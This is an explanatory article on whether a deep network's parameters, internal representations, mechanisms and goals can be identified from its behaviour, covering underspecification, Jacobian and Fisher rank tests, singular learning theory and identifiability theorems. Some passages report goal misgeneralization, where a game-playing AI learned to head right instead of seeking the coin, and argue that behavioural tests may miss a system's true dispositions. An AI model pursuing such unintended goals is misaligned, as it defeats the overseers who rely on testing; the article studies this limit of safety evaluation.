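# The Degrees of Freedom thesis: whether a deep network's parameters can be identified from its behaviour, and why it matters for AI safety

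## What the claim says and the four questions inside it

The Degrees of Freedom thesis is the claim that many different parameter settings of a very complex statistical model, such as a deep neural network, may fit the data equally well, so the network's behaviour may not reveal how it works inside. This matters for AI safety because developers judge AI systems largely by testing their behaviour. If two systems can pass the same tests but work differently inside, passing is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

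"Degrees of Freedom thesis" is not an established label and has no known author. Researchers discuss the idea under other names, including underspecification, non-identifiability and parameter redundancy. These names differ slightly in meaning because the claim combines several questions that can have different answers.

### Models, parameters and training

A statistical model is a formula containing numbers to be chosen, called parameters. For example, the formula price = a × area + b predicts the price of a flat from its floor area, and its parameters are a and b. Each choice of a and b gives a straight line, and fitting the model means choosing the line closest to the known sales. Two sales of flats of different sizes determine the line exactly. But suppose the model is a curve with three parameters, price = a × area² + b × area + c. Infinitely many such curves pass through the same two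 sales, and any two of them predict different prices for every flat of any other size.

A neural network is a much longer formula of this sort. It consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers, and a network with several layers is called "deep". Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a parameter called a weight, adds the results and one more parameter called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In many networks this function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. If the graph of the fixed function were a straight line, all the layers together would reduce to a single straight-line formula.

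Training sets the parameters. It starts from random values, measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The developers then compute a test score, the network's success rate on examples they kept out of training. These examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a good score is direct evidence of how the network performs on similar examples, but only indirect evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

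A network's function is the complete map from every possible input to its output, while its observed behaviour covers only the inputs that somebody has tried. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10 to the power 1,888 forms, and a test set may hold ten thousand of them. Nearly all the rest are visual noise that nobody will submit, so the number exaggerates the practical gap. The gap is more serious for a chatbot, because the untried inputs include many ordinary requests.

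### The four questions

1. Do the data fix the function? Image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training scored practically the same on a standard test, and then spread much further apart on corrupted images, according to Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021).
2. Does the function fix the parameters, or at least the representations (the patterns of internal activity with which a network encodes its inputs)? Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, show two small networks that draw effectively the same picture of a skull, one out of orderly symmetric parts and the other out of a disorganised patchwork.
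3. Do the parameters fix one explanation? Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, took a tiny network whose every parameter they knew and found two different algorithms that both matched its workings perfectly.
4. Does behaviour fix the goals? In a video game where the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, an AI player that is after the coin and one that simply heads right do the same thing. When the experimenters behind *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin, their player often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

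A yes to one of these questions does not bring a yes to the next. A network small enough to work out by hand shows this for the step from function to parameters. It takes one number x, has two neurons and no biases, and computes

output = v₁ × ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ × ReLU(w₂x).

Suppose somebody has tested the network only on positive numbers, and each time it returned six times the input. These data do not determine the function. The setting w₁ = 1, v₁ = 6, w₂ = −1, v₂ = 0 fits them and returns 0 for every negative number. Changing v₂ to −6 gives the same outputs on positive numbers but turns −3 into −18. One more trial, at −1, is enough to determine the function. A network of this form is a straight line on each side of zero, and both lines pass through zero, so its outputs at 1 and −1 determine its output everywhere. If the trial at −1 gives −6, the function is 6x for every x.

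The parameters are still undetermined. The first neuron could have w₁ = 1 and v₁ = 6, or 2 and 3, or 1/2 and 12, and the two neurons could swap places. The function determines only that each neuron's two weights multiply to six.

Rescalings and swaps of this kind, the trivial symmetries, are harmless. The difference between the skull networks matters more. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the orderly network, the mouth changed height or an eye winked, but the image was still a skull. Varying single weights in the other network produced meaningless distortions. Unmodified, the two networks draw the same picture. This limits what the second question can mean for safety, because two networks with exactly the same function give the same harmful answers to the same inputs, whatever goes on inside them. The difference in their parameters begins to matter when somebody trains the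 network further, edits it, or tries to understand its internal workings.

Arguments about safety sometimes conflate these questions. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard testing cannot assure safety, because two networks with equal success on the training examples may work differently inside and therefore behave differently on new inputs. That conclusion holds if the different computations produce different outputs on untested inputs. They need not, as the skulls and the rescaled neurons show. The argument therefore depends on the first question, whether the data fix the function.

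Knowing every parameter does not settle the third question either. A mechanistic explanation specifies an algorithm that the network runs and where in the network it runs. Méloux and colleagues used the XOR task, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both algorithms always give the same answers, but through different intermediate steps. A complete list of a network's weights is not labelled with the algorithm it implements, and more than one candidate algorithm can pass the tests that researchers use to decide between them.

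A network's goals are a further question. Suppose an analysis of the coin-game player did produce a single explanation of its choices, that the network scores each possible move and takes the one with the highest score. We would then know how the player chooses, but not whether the score follows the coin or the wall behind it, because the two stood side by side in every level examined so far. A full explanation would include what the score responds to, but finding that out requires levels where the coin and the wall are in different places, and the training levels include none. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes the same problem in safety testing generally, where two hypotheses about what a system is disposed to do can predict identical results on a finite set of tests and opposite conduct elsewhere.

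Answering no to one of the four questions doesn't settle the others, and neither does answering yes. Nobody can recover the order of the neurons in the little network from its outputs, but its safety doesn't depend on that order. The argument "the parameters cannot be identified, therefore nobody can know whether the system is safe" skips several steps. Some networks also have parameters that can be identified. *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (2025) proves that the function determines the parameters, apart from trivial symmetries, for a class of networks that raise a number to a power instead of applying ReLU.

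D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good test results. They focus on cases where those models behave differently in use, which is the first question. They list "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity" as names for closely related work. Phuong's doctoral thesis, *Underspecification in Deep Learning* (2021), comes closest to the wording of the Degrees of Freedom thesis. She describes "redundant degrees of freedom" on two levels, since many functions fit any given dataset and many parameter settings express any given function. She calls the second level parameterisation redundancy.

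Statisticians would call this non-identifiability, meaning roughly that different parameter values produce the same observations. The web page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* uses "partial identification" instead, because some weights do lead to different functions. An observer can at best learn which family of equivalent weights a network belongs to, not which member it is. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, call it solution degeneracy when networks trained to equal success on one task develop different internal solutions.

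### The older problem: markets and theories

This difficulty is much older than neural networks, and the textbook example comes from economics. Suppose a market settles every day at a price of 4, with 6 units sold. Buyers may want 10 − price units while sellers offer 2 + price, both of which equal 6 at a price of 4. But a demand of 14 − 2 × price and a supply of 3 × price − 6 meet at the same point. Another year of the same daily figures would not show which pair of curves is right, because both predict them perfectly. If the government then taxes each unit by 2, sales fall to 5 under the first pair and to 3.6 under the second.

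A different kind of observation does help. If buyers' incomes rise, and income has no effect on sellers, the demand curve shifts but the supply curve doesn't, so the new meeting point is a second point on the supply curve. If that point is a price of 5 with 7 units sold, supply rises by one unit for each unit of price, which rules out the second pair. The slope of the demand curve remains unknown. This method also relies on the assumption that buyers' incomes don't affect sellers, which the economist could not have derived from the prices and quantities alone.

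Philosophers of science know a harder version of this problem. Two theories are observationally equivalent when all their testable predictions agree. In Newton's mechanics, every measurement would come out the same whether the whole universe was at rest in absolute space or drifting through it at a constant speed in a straight line. This version is harder because no experiment could distinguish the two universes, whereas a tax that nobody has yet tried would distinguish the two markets.

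Both versions occur in neural networks. When several functions fit the tests, as in the market example, some untried input would tell them apart, but we may not know which one. When several parameter settings give the same function, no input can tell them apart, just as no measurement can distinguish Newton's universes. But a developer can open the file and read the parameters, whereas a physicist can't look up the speed of the universe. The second question is therefore a barrier for someone who can only query the system, while the company that trained it first runs into difficulty with the third question, which is what the parameters mean.

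### Which degrees of freedom

In the thesis, "degrees of freedom" refers to the room that the data leave for a model's parameters to vary, so more freedom means that less is settled about the parameters. The phrase has a different meaning in significance tests, where it measures how much independent information the data still hold, and more is better. For example, if ten numbers have a known average, nine of them can vary freely and the average then determines the tenth, so an estimate of their spread has nine degrees of freedom. *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks* (2016) uses the phrase in a third sense, for a measure of a model's complexity that in deep networks is generally much lower than the number of parameters.

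The forum post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* shows why the number of parameters minus the number of data points is a misleading measure of the size of the problem. If you fit a polynomial of degree 500,000 to 50,000 points, about 450,000 degrees of freedom are left over, and you should expect dreadful predictions on new points. A neural network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits does well on new digits, even though it has spare degrees of freedom too. In Communications of the ACM, the statistician Andrea Montanari explained that a heavily overparameterised model has a huge, complex manifold (roughly, a curved surface in many dimensions) of parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly. Phuong describes the usual explanation for why training still tends to find a good one, an inductive bias by which the architecture and the training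 method together favour some of the fitting functions over others, and the favoured ones are often good.

This freedom may even be part of what makes networks useful. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) links the lack of identifiability to an ability to pick up at least a weak relationship in any nontrivial data, which sets networks apart from other smooth parametric models. We know from the subtraction that many solutions exist, but we have to measure how far apart the ones that training finds are. A bias that is favourable on familiar inputs need not be favourable on unfamiliar ones. The image classifiers that agreed on the standard test were products of the same bias, yet they disagreed on corrupted pictures.

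## How an identifiability analysis is done

An identifiability analysis shows which of a model's parameters could be determined from a given kind of observation. The analyst starts from the model rather than from data, and asks whether two different parameter settings would produce the same observations.

### The definition and its weaker forms

Let θ stand for a complete parameter setting, and P_θ for the probabilities that the model gives to every possible observation when its parameters are θ. For a network without any randomness, P_θ amounts to the function. The model is identifiable if

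P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′,

which means that no two settings produce the same observations. P_θ describes what an observer would learn from unlimited data, so if a parameter fails this definition, more data of the same kind won't help. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) draw the consequence that nobody can consistently estimate an unidentified parameter: no method will reliably approach its true value as the data accumulate.

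Many useful models fail the full definition, so statisticians also work with weaker forms. A setting is locally identifiable if no other setting close to it gives the same observations. In the model output = θ²x, θ = 2 and θ = −2 give the same outputs, but each is locally identifiable because no other value near it gives those outputs. Identification is partial when the observations determine only some parameters or combinations of parameters. It is set-valued when they only narrow a parameter to a range. If 80 of 100 people answer a survey and 60 of them say yes, then between 60 and 80 of the 100 would say yes. A survey of a million people with the same response rate would leave just as wide a range of percentages.

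Finally, a model can be identifiable up to a stated symmetry. This means that any two settings that give the same observations differ only by a change the analyst has listed, such as reordering the neurons. The theorem about polynomial networks mentioned above has this form.

### What the analyst has to fix first

A network with two neurons is large enough to show the whole procedure. Its input x is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and it computes

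f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·ReLU(w₂·x + b₂) + c.

Here w₁ and w₂ are pairs of weights. To compute w₁·x, the network multiplies each weight in w₁ by the matching number in x and adds the results. The nine parameters are the four weights in w₁ and w₂, the biases b₁ and b₂, the outgoing weights a₁ and a₂, and c. If w₁ = (1, 0), b₁ = 0, a₁ = 1, w₂ = (0, 1), b₂ = −1, a₂ = 2 and c = 0, then the function is ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1), and at the input (2, 3) it gives 2 + 4 = 6.

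"Can we identify the parameters of this network?" has no answer until the analyst has made four choices.

1. The model class. Here it is all networks of this form with exactly two neurons. If the class also includes networks with three, the function no longer determines even how many neurons are at work, because a third neuron with an outgoing weight of zero changes nothing, and neither does replacing neuron 1 with two copies at half strength.
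2. The observations allowed. Somebody who can submit any input learns more than somebody with a fixed set of data, and somebody who can read the activity of single neurons learns more again.
3. The differences to ignore. With w₁ = (3, 0) and a₁ = 1/3, neuron 1 contributes ⅓·ReLU(3x₁), which is ReLU(x₁) as before. Most analysts would ignore this rescaling. It is still a real difference for anyone who can look inside, since at (2, 3) the neuron's activity is now 6 instead of 2.
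4. Whether approximate recovery counts. Raising a₁ from 1 to 1.001 changes the output at (2, 3) by 0.002, and rounding could hide that.

There is no standard tolerance for the last choice. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) leaves it as an open problem and suggests choosing the tolerance to suit the question. For example, someone comparing networks trained from different random starts might set it at about the size of the variation between them.

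### The local test

Trying every pair of settings is impossible, but there is a quick test for settings close together. The analyst asks how much the output at each input changes when one parameter increases slightly. These rates of change form a table, the Jacobian matrix, with a row for every input and a column for every parameter. This is the table for the two-neuron network at four inputs, where w₁₁ and w₁₂ are the two numbers in w₁, and w₂₁ and w₂₂ those in w₂:

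| Input | w₁₁ | w₁₂ | b₁ | a₁ | w₂₁ | w₂₂ | b₂ | a₂ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros come from silent neurons, whose ReLU receives a negative number and returns zero. At (−1, 0) both neurons are silent, so only c affects the output.

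The columns for w₁₁ and a₁ are identical, and remain so whatever inputs we add. If w₁₁ rises slightly and a₁ falls by the same amount, the two effects cancel at every input. This is again the rescaling of neuron 1, in a small step. Neuron 2 has a similar relation, since the column for a₂ is always half the difference between the columns for w₂₂ and b₂. There are no other such relations, so the nine columns contain seven independent ones. This number is called the rank, and it is also the functional dimension of the network at this setting, which is the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes can alter the function. Varied inputs can recover these seven directions, which correspond to the seven numbers in the combinations a₁w₁, a₁b₁, a₂w₂, a₂b₂ and c.

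Seven well-chosen inputs are enough to reach the full rank, for example (−1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, −1), (−1, 2), (−1, 3) and (−2, 2). Fewer than seven would not be enough, because each input adds one row and so raises the rank by at most one. The post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* uses this to show that a large network with N parameters and k training examples, each with a single number as output, usually has at least N − k directions in which the parameters can move without changing the outputs on those examples. There may be many more. For example, if a thousand inputs all leave both neurons in the example network inactive, their rows are identical and the rank is one.

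Statisticians usually state the test in terms of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitively the probabilities of the observations depend on the parameters. If the network's outputs have normally distributed errors of constant variance, each entry of this matrix is the average product of two columns of the Jacobian, divided by that variance. The introductory post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* notes that the matrix is degenerate (its rank is less than the number of parameters) exactly when the columns are linearly dependent. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that under weak conditions a parameter setting is locally identifiable if and only if the information matrix has full rank.

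One of the conditions matters a great deal for neural networks. The rank must be constant in a neighbourhood of the setting, as the notes *Rothenberg (1971)* explain. In the earlier example, output = θ²x, the rate of change with θ is 2θx, so the rank is one everywhere except at θ = 0, where it is zero. θ = 0 is globally identifiable, because no other setting gives an output of zero for every input, but the test would suggest that it is unidentifiable. So a low rank at an exceptional point may not mean that the parameter is unidentifiable there, though a full rank is good evidence of local identifiability.

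The test examines only small changes, so it also misses equivalent settings far away, such as the one obtained by swapping the two neurons. In a network this small, we can find all the equivalent settings by hand. The graph of f has creases along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. A neuron produces a crease where its sum crosses zero, so each line must come from one neuron, which determines the direction of that neuron's weights and the ratio of its bias to them. Where x₁ < 0 and x₂ < 1, the output is 0 throughout. The neurons' slopes point in different directions and can't cancel, so both neurons must be inactive there, and c = 0. The slopes beyond the creases, 1 and 2, then fix the products of inner and outgoing weights. The fibre, the set of all settings that compute f, therefore consists of the rescalings of the two neurons, with or without swapping them. Answering the same question for larger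 ReLU networks requires general theorems.

### When the data leave a neuron silent

Now suppose the inputs are less varied, so that every data point has a negative first coordinate, say between −5 and −1, while the second coordinate still falls on both sides of 1. Neuron 1 is then inactive on every data point, so its four columns contain only zeros. Neuron 2 still contributes three independent columns and c contributes one, so the rank falls from seven to four.

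This loss is more serious than the two rescalings. With a₁ = 1 the network gives 6 at (2, 3). With a₁ = 100 it fits every data point equally well but gives 200 + 4 = 204 at (2, 3). Of the five free directions, then, two never alter the function and three alter it only at inputs outside the data. Counting free directions doesn't distinguish the two kinds, but adding inputs does. One input with a positive first coordinate removes one of the three, and three suitable inputs remove them all, while the rescalings remain however many inputs are added.

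Biologists make a similar distinction. They often model cells with differential equations whose parameters are reaction rates, but they can measure only some of the substances involved. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, call a parameter structurally non-identifiable if other parameters can fully compensate for a change in it, leaving the model's output the same. They call it practically non-identifiable if the existing data don't give it a finite confidence interval but more measurements of the same quantities would. In these terms, the rescalings of the two-neuron network are a structural problem and the silent neuron is a practical one.

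To tell them apart, Wieland and colleagues recommend the profile likelihood. The analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots how good the best fit is at each value. Suppose the inputs are varied and the analyst profiles a₁. With a₁ fixed at 5, the refit gives w₁ = (1/5, 0), and with a₁ fixed at 10, it gives w₁ = (1/10, 0). The fit is equally good at every positive value of a₁, so the profile is flat there, which is the sign of a structural problem. *Determining Structurally Identifiable Parameter Combinations Using Subset Profiling* (2013) points out that the refitted values can also reveal which combination of parameters the data determine. In this example, it is the product of a₁ and w₁₁, which always equals 1.

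To illustrate practical identifiability, suppose we already know that w₁ = (1, 0) and a₁ = 1, and want to estimate b₁ from the data whose first coordinates lie between −5 and −1. Neuron 1 outputs zero on these data whenever b₁ is at most 1, so every such b₁ fits perfectly, while larger values soon fit badly. The profile is therefore flat up to b₁ = 1 and rises above it. One new measurement at (4, 0), where the output is 4, shows that b₁ = 0.

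The Fisher matrix can mislead here, because it uses only the slope or curvature at the best-fitting setting. For b₁ it is zero, which looks like a structural problem. It can also make a parameter look better determined than it is. Suppose a substance decays at an unknown rate k, so that a fraction e^(−k) is left after an hour, and we measure 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. The best estimate of k is about 3, and the Fisher calculation gives a 95% interval from about 1 to 5. But a rate of 50 would leave almost nothing, which is also within the error of the measurement. The profile likelihood gives the correct interval, from about 1.9 to infinity.

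The usual remedy for a structural problem is to rewrite the model with fewer parameters. In our example, both outgoing weights are positive, so we could fix a₁ and a₂ at 1 and keep the other seven parameters without losing any information about the function. Wieland and colleagues mention a procedure that found two groups of non-identifiable parameters in a model with 75 parameters and rewrote the model within minutes. Modern AI systems are far larger. A network with a billion parameters has a Fisher matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, and profiling the network would mean retraining it many times for each parameter.

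Predictions matter more than parameter values for safety, and Wieland and colleagues also describe a profile for predictions. The analyst fixes a prediction instead of a parameter, and finds the best fit to the data among all settings that make that prediction. With the data that silence neuron 1, any output at (2, 3) is compatible with a perfect fit, because the output there is 4 + 2a₁ and a₁ is free. At (−2, 3), which has data points on all sides, neuron 1 is silent and the output must be 4. Wieland and colleagues recommend taking new measurements where the prediction is most uncertain. Someone testing an AI system would therefore look for inputs on which models with the same test results disagree, rather than add more inputs like those already tested.

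### Why a raw parameter count misleads

The two-neuron network has nine parameters, but its data constrain only seven or four directions in parameter space, depending on the inputs. This difference matters beyond identifiability because statisticians often measure a model's complexity by its number of parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for choosing between models, adds a penalty of (d/2) log n to the misfit of a model with d parameters and n data points.

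Replacing d with the rank works when the free parameters have no effect at all and the others affect the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) through squared terms. It fails for output = θ²x at θ = 0, where the rank is zero even though changing θ changes the function. *DSLT 1* gives a similar case and calls the resulting count of zero effective dimensions ridiculous.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a better count of effective parameters by measuring volume. A model is regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher matrix has full rank everywhere, and singular otherwise, so neural networks are singular. Around a local minimum of the loss, V(ε) is the volume of parameter settings whose loss is higher than the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*,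 Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) call λ the local learning coefficient. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so 2λ serves as the effective number of parameters.

Three examples show how λ measures the number of effective parameters. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε. The area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1 and there are two effective parameters. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2 and there is one effective parameter. If the output is θ²x and θ is near 0, the loss is proportional to θ⁴. The range of settings with a loss below ε then has a width proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and there is half an effective parameter. θ counts as only half a parameter because small changes to it affect the loss much less than small changes to a parameter with a squared effect.

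For the two-neuron network with varied inputs, λ = (9 − 2)/2 = 3.5, because the two rescalings leave the outputs unchanged and the loss grows quadratically in the other seven directions. When neuron 1 is silent, λ is 2. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) proves that at certain points of polynomial networks, the coefficient is also half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetries.

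Lau and colleagues also prove that smooth, reversible changes of the parameters don't affect λ. Simpler measures of how flat the loss is around a solution lack this property. Changing w₁ from (1, 0) to (3, 0) and a₁ from 1 to 1/3 makes the loss nine times as sharply curved in the direction of a₁, but the network computes the same function and λ is still 3.5.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in a million dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ with a random walk. They start at the trained setting and repeatedly take a small step that combines three influences: the direction that lowers the loss, random noise, and a pull back towards the starting point. Then they calculate

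estimate of λ = (n / log n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start).

The noise raises the loss by pushing the parameters along every direction that matters, and free directions add nothing. For the two-neuron network with 10,000 varied data points, the average loss should rise by about 0.0032, and multiplying that increase by 10,000 / 9.21 gives back 3.5.

The method passed its hardest numerical test on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no ReLU or similar function between them. Mathematicians have worked out these networks' true coefficients, and the estimates matched them in networks with up to 100 million parameters. For ResNet18, an image classifier, the true value is unknown, so the researchers could only compare estimates with each other. Training with larger steps, smaller batches of examples or more momentum (a setting that carries part of each step over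 into the next) gave lower estimates and better test accuracy. This pattern is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the absolute values are right for such networks.

Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, point out that the random walk is not guaranteed to converge. Their own algorithm gives exact coefficients, which researchers can use to check the estimates, but only for two-parameter models whose loss behaves like a polynomial. They applied it to polynomial networks that reuse the same weights in every layer and found that the effective complexity can fall as the number of layers grows, so the number of layers is evidently no more reliable a measure of complexity than the number of parameters. Exact values are rare for larger networks, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients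 of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for an upper bound instead.

Bushnaq and colleagues observe that λ counts settings with equal loss, which don't necessarily compute the same function. Two classifiers, for example, may each get 90% of the answers right but make different mistakes. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of a changed network and those of the original, which is zero only if the two agree on every training input. The two networks may still differ on other inputs. If the training data never activate neuron 1, the networks with a₁ = 1 and a₁ = 100 have a behavioural loss of zero relative to each other.

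They also want to count settings that are nearly equivalent, so they measure the exponent at a chosen tolerance ε instead of letting ε shrink to zero. The exponent can depend heavily on the tolerance. In their example the loss is c²w² + w⁴, with c a small constant. If c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. For tolerances well above 0.0001, the fourth power dominates and the exponent is about 1/4, while for tolerances well below it the exponent is 1/2. The same parameter therefore counts as half a parameter at the larger tolerances and a whole one at the smaller.

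### Does the theory explain why networks generalise?

Singular learning theory has attracted attention mainly for its claim about which solutions learning favours. Bayesian learning gives every parameter setting a weight according to how well it fits the data. Watanabe's theory implies that the total weight around a solution depends on n × loss + λ log n, where n is the number of data points, and that a lower value means more weight. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 4 but a loss that is higher by 0.001. Ignoring smaller terms, the solution with λ = 4 gets more weight until there are about 67,000 data points, and the solution with λ = 10 gets more after that. If the losses are equal, the solution with the lower λ eventually gets more weight. This would be an inductive bias towards solutions with fewer effective parameters.

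Developers, however, train networks by gradient descent, the step-by-step method described earlier, which ends at a single setting. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who use the theory in their argument about alignment, acknowledge that this setting need not be among the most probable ones in the Bayesian sense. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) somewhat narrows this gap between theory and practice by showing that one noisy version of gradient descent drifts towards the more degenerate solutions when its steps are small. But the result assumes a particularly smooth loss, and networks with ReLU would need a separate theory.

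The forum post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* raises a more basic objection, which would hold even if training were perfectly Bayesian. A low λ means that many nearby parameter settings give almost the same function, but that function may not be simple or do well on new inputs. Which functions have a low λ depends on how the model turns parameters into functions, which the general theory does not specify.

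The theory doesn't rule out a model that is biased towards more complicated functions. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and outputs (1 − (1 − θ)³)·x², which is 0 when θ = 0 and x² when θ = 1. The function changes quickly with θ near θ = 0, where λ is 1/2, and hardly changes near θ = 1, where λ is 1/6. If we choose θ at random between −1 and 2, the coefficient of x² is about 300 times as likely to be within 0.001 of 1 as within 0.001 of 0, so the model is biased towards x² over the simpler function 0. The post's example is a model of fourth-degree polynomials with 15 parameters, and it treats x⁴ as having a lower λ than simpler solutions.

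The mathematician Daniel Murfet, a co-author of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, replied in the comments. He wasn't sure that the polynomial example had the coefficients given in the post, but he agreed that some models behave this way. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data can do well on new examples at all, because the penalty depends on λ, which can be much smaller than half the number of parameters. But he conceded that the theory has no deep explanation yet for why neural networks in particular do well on the data that people actually give them, and that some introductions to it had given readers the wrong impression. The post's author accepted this as an accurate statement of his criticism. He also thinks that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, though the theory doesn't prove it.

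The concession matters for anyone who hopes to use λ as a sign that a network will behave well on unfamiliar inputs. In the two-neuron network, silencing neuron 1 lowers λ from 3.5 to 2, so the solution is simpler by this measure. But in that case the output at (2, 3) could be 6, 204 or anything else.

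## Theorems on whether a network's function fixes its parameters

Suppose an observer knows a network's exact output for every possible input. The remaining question is whether a different parameter setting could compute the same function. For the two-neuron network, the only alternatives were rescalings and swaps. Mathematicians have looked for similar results about larger networks since the early 1990s. The answers depend on the activation function, the widths of the layers and, in ReLU networks, the parameter setting itself.

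### Smooth neurons

The early theorems concern neurons that apply an S-shaped function instead of ReLU. An example is tanh (the hyperbolic tangent), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged. Together, sign reversals and reorderings of the neurons give a layer of ten neurons about 3.7 billion equivalent parameter settings.

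In *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map*, Sussmann (1992) considered networks with one hidden layer between the input and the output. He proved that if such a network is minimal, meaning that no smaller network computes the same function, it has no other equivalents of the same size.

A small case shows how a smooth function can reveal its parameters. Take one input x and the network

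output = a₁·tanh(w₁x + b₁) + a₂·tanh(w₂x + b₂),

where both incoming weights are positive and w₁ is the smaller. For large x, tanh(wx + b) falls short of 1 by about 2e^(−2b) × e^(−2wx). This shortfall dies away more slowly for neuron 1, so far to the right almost all the remaining change in the output comes from that neuron. The rate of decay gives w₁ and the size gives a₁e^(−2b₁). The same measurement far to the left gives a₁e^(2b₁), and these two numbers determine a₁ and b₁. We can then subtract neuron 1 from the function and treat neuron 2 in the same way. The measurements have to be extraordinarily precise. If w₂ = 3 and b₂ = 0, the shortfall of neuron 2 at x = 5 is about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

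Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a Neural Net from Its Output*, proved that if two tanh networks of any depth compute the same function, and their parameters meet a few conditions that almost every setting meets, then they have the same number of layers, the same number of neurons in each layer, and the same parameters apart from reorderings and sign reversals. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that this early work covers activation functions no longer in common use and assumes full knowledge of the function, which nobody has in practice.

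A network is reducible, meaning not minimal, if it has a neuron it doesn't need, such as a duplicate or one with an outgoing weight of zero. Reducible networks have many more equivalents than minimal ones. For example, two tanh neurons that each have an incoming weight of 1 and no bias together compute 3·tanh(x) whenever their outgoing weights add up to 3, as 50 and −47 do. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, characterised the equivalents of reducible tanh networks with one hidden layer. Any two equivalents are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function stays the same, and seven segments are enough if most of the neurons are redundant. The equivalents of a minimal tanh network, by contrast, are isolated from one another. A tanh network is reducible only if its parameters meet an exact condition,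 such as an outgoing weight of zero, so parameters chosen at random will practically never give a reducible network.

### How creases reveal the weights of a ReLU network

In a ReLU network the function consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. We have seen that a neuron in the first layer leaves a straight crease where its sum crosses zero. In deeper layers the creases bend. For example, take the function

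f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − 2),

which has two neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The second-layer neuron becomes active where ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) = 2. If both inputs are positive, this is the slanting line from (0, 1) to (2, 0). To the left of x₁ = 0 the first neuron is silent, and the condition becomes x₂ = 1, a horizontal line. Below x₂ = 0 it becomes x₁ = 2, a vertical line. The second-layer neuron therefore leaves one long crease with two bends, and the bends lie exactly where it crosses the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, on which the first-layer neurons switch.

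An observer can tell which layer a crease comes from by looking at where it crosses a crease from another layer. The crease from the earlier layer normally stays straight, while the one from the later layer bends. The observer can also work out a weight from the change in slope across a crease. Above the horizontal part of the long crease, the function's slopes in the directions x₁ and x₂ are (0, 2) on one side of x₁ = 0 and (1, 2) on the other. The difference, (1, 0), is the pair of weights going into the first neuron, multiplied by the weights on the way from that neuron to the output. Once the observer has chosen a scale for the first neuron, this determines the next weight. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, use this kind of reasoning to identify the weights and biases one layer at a time.

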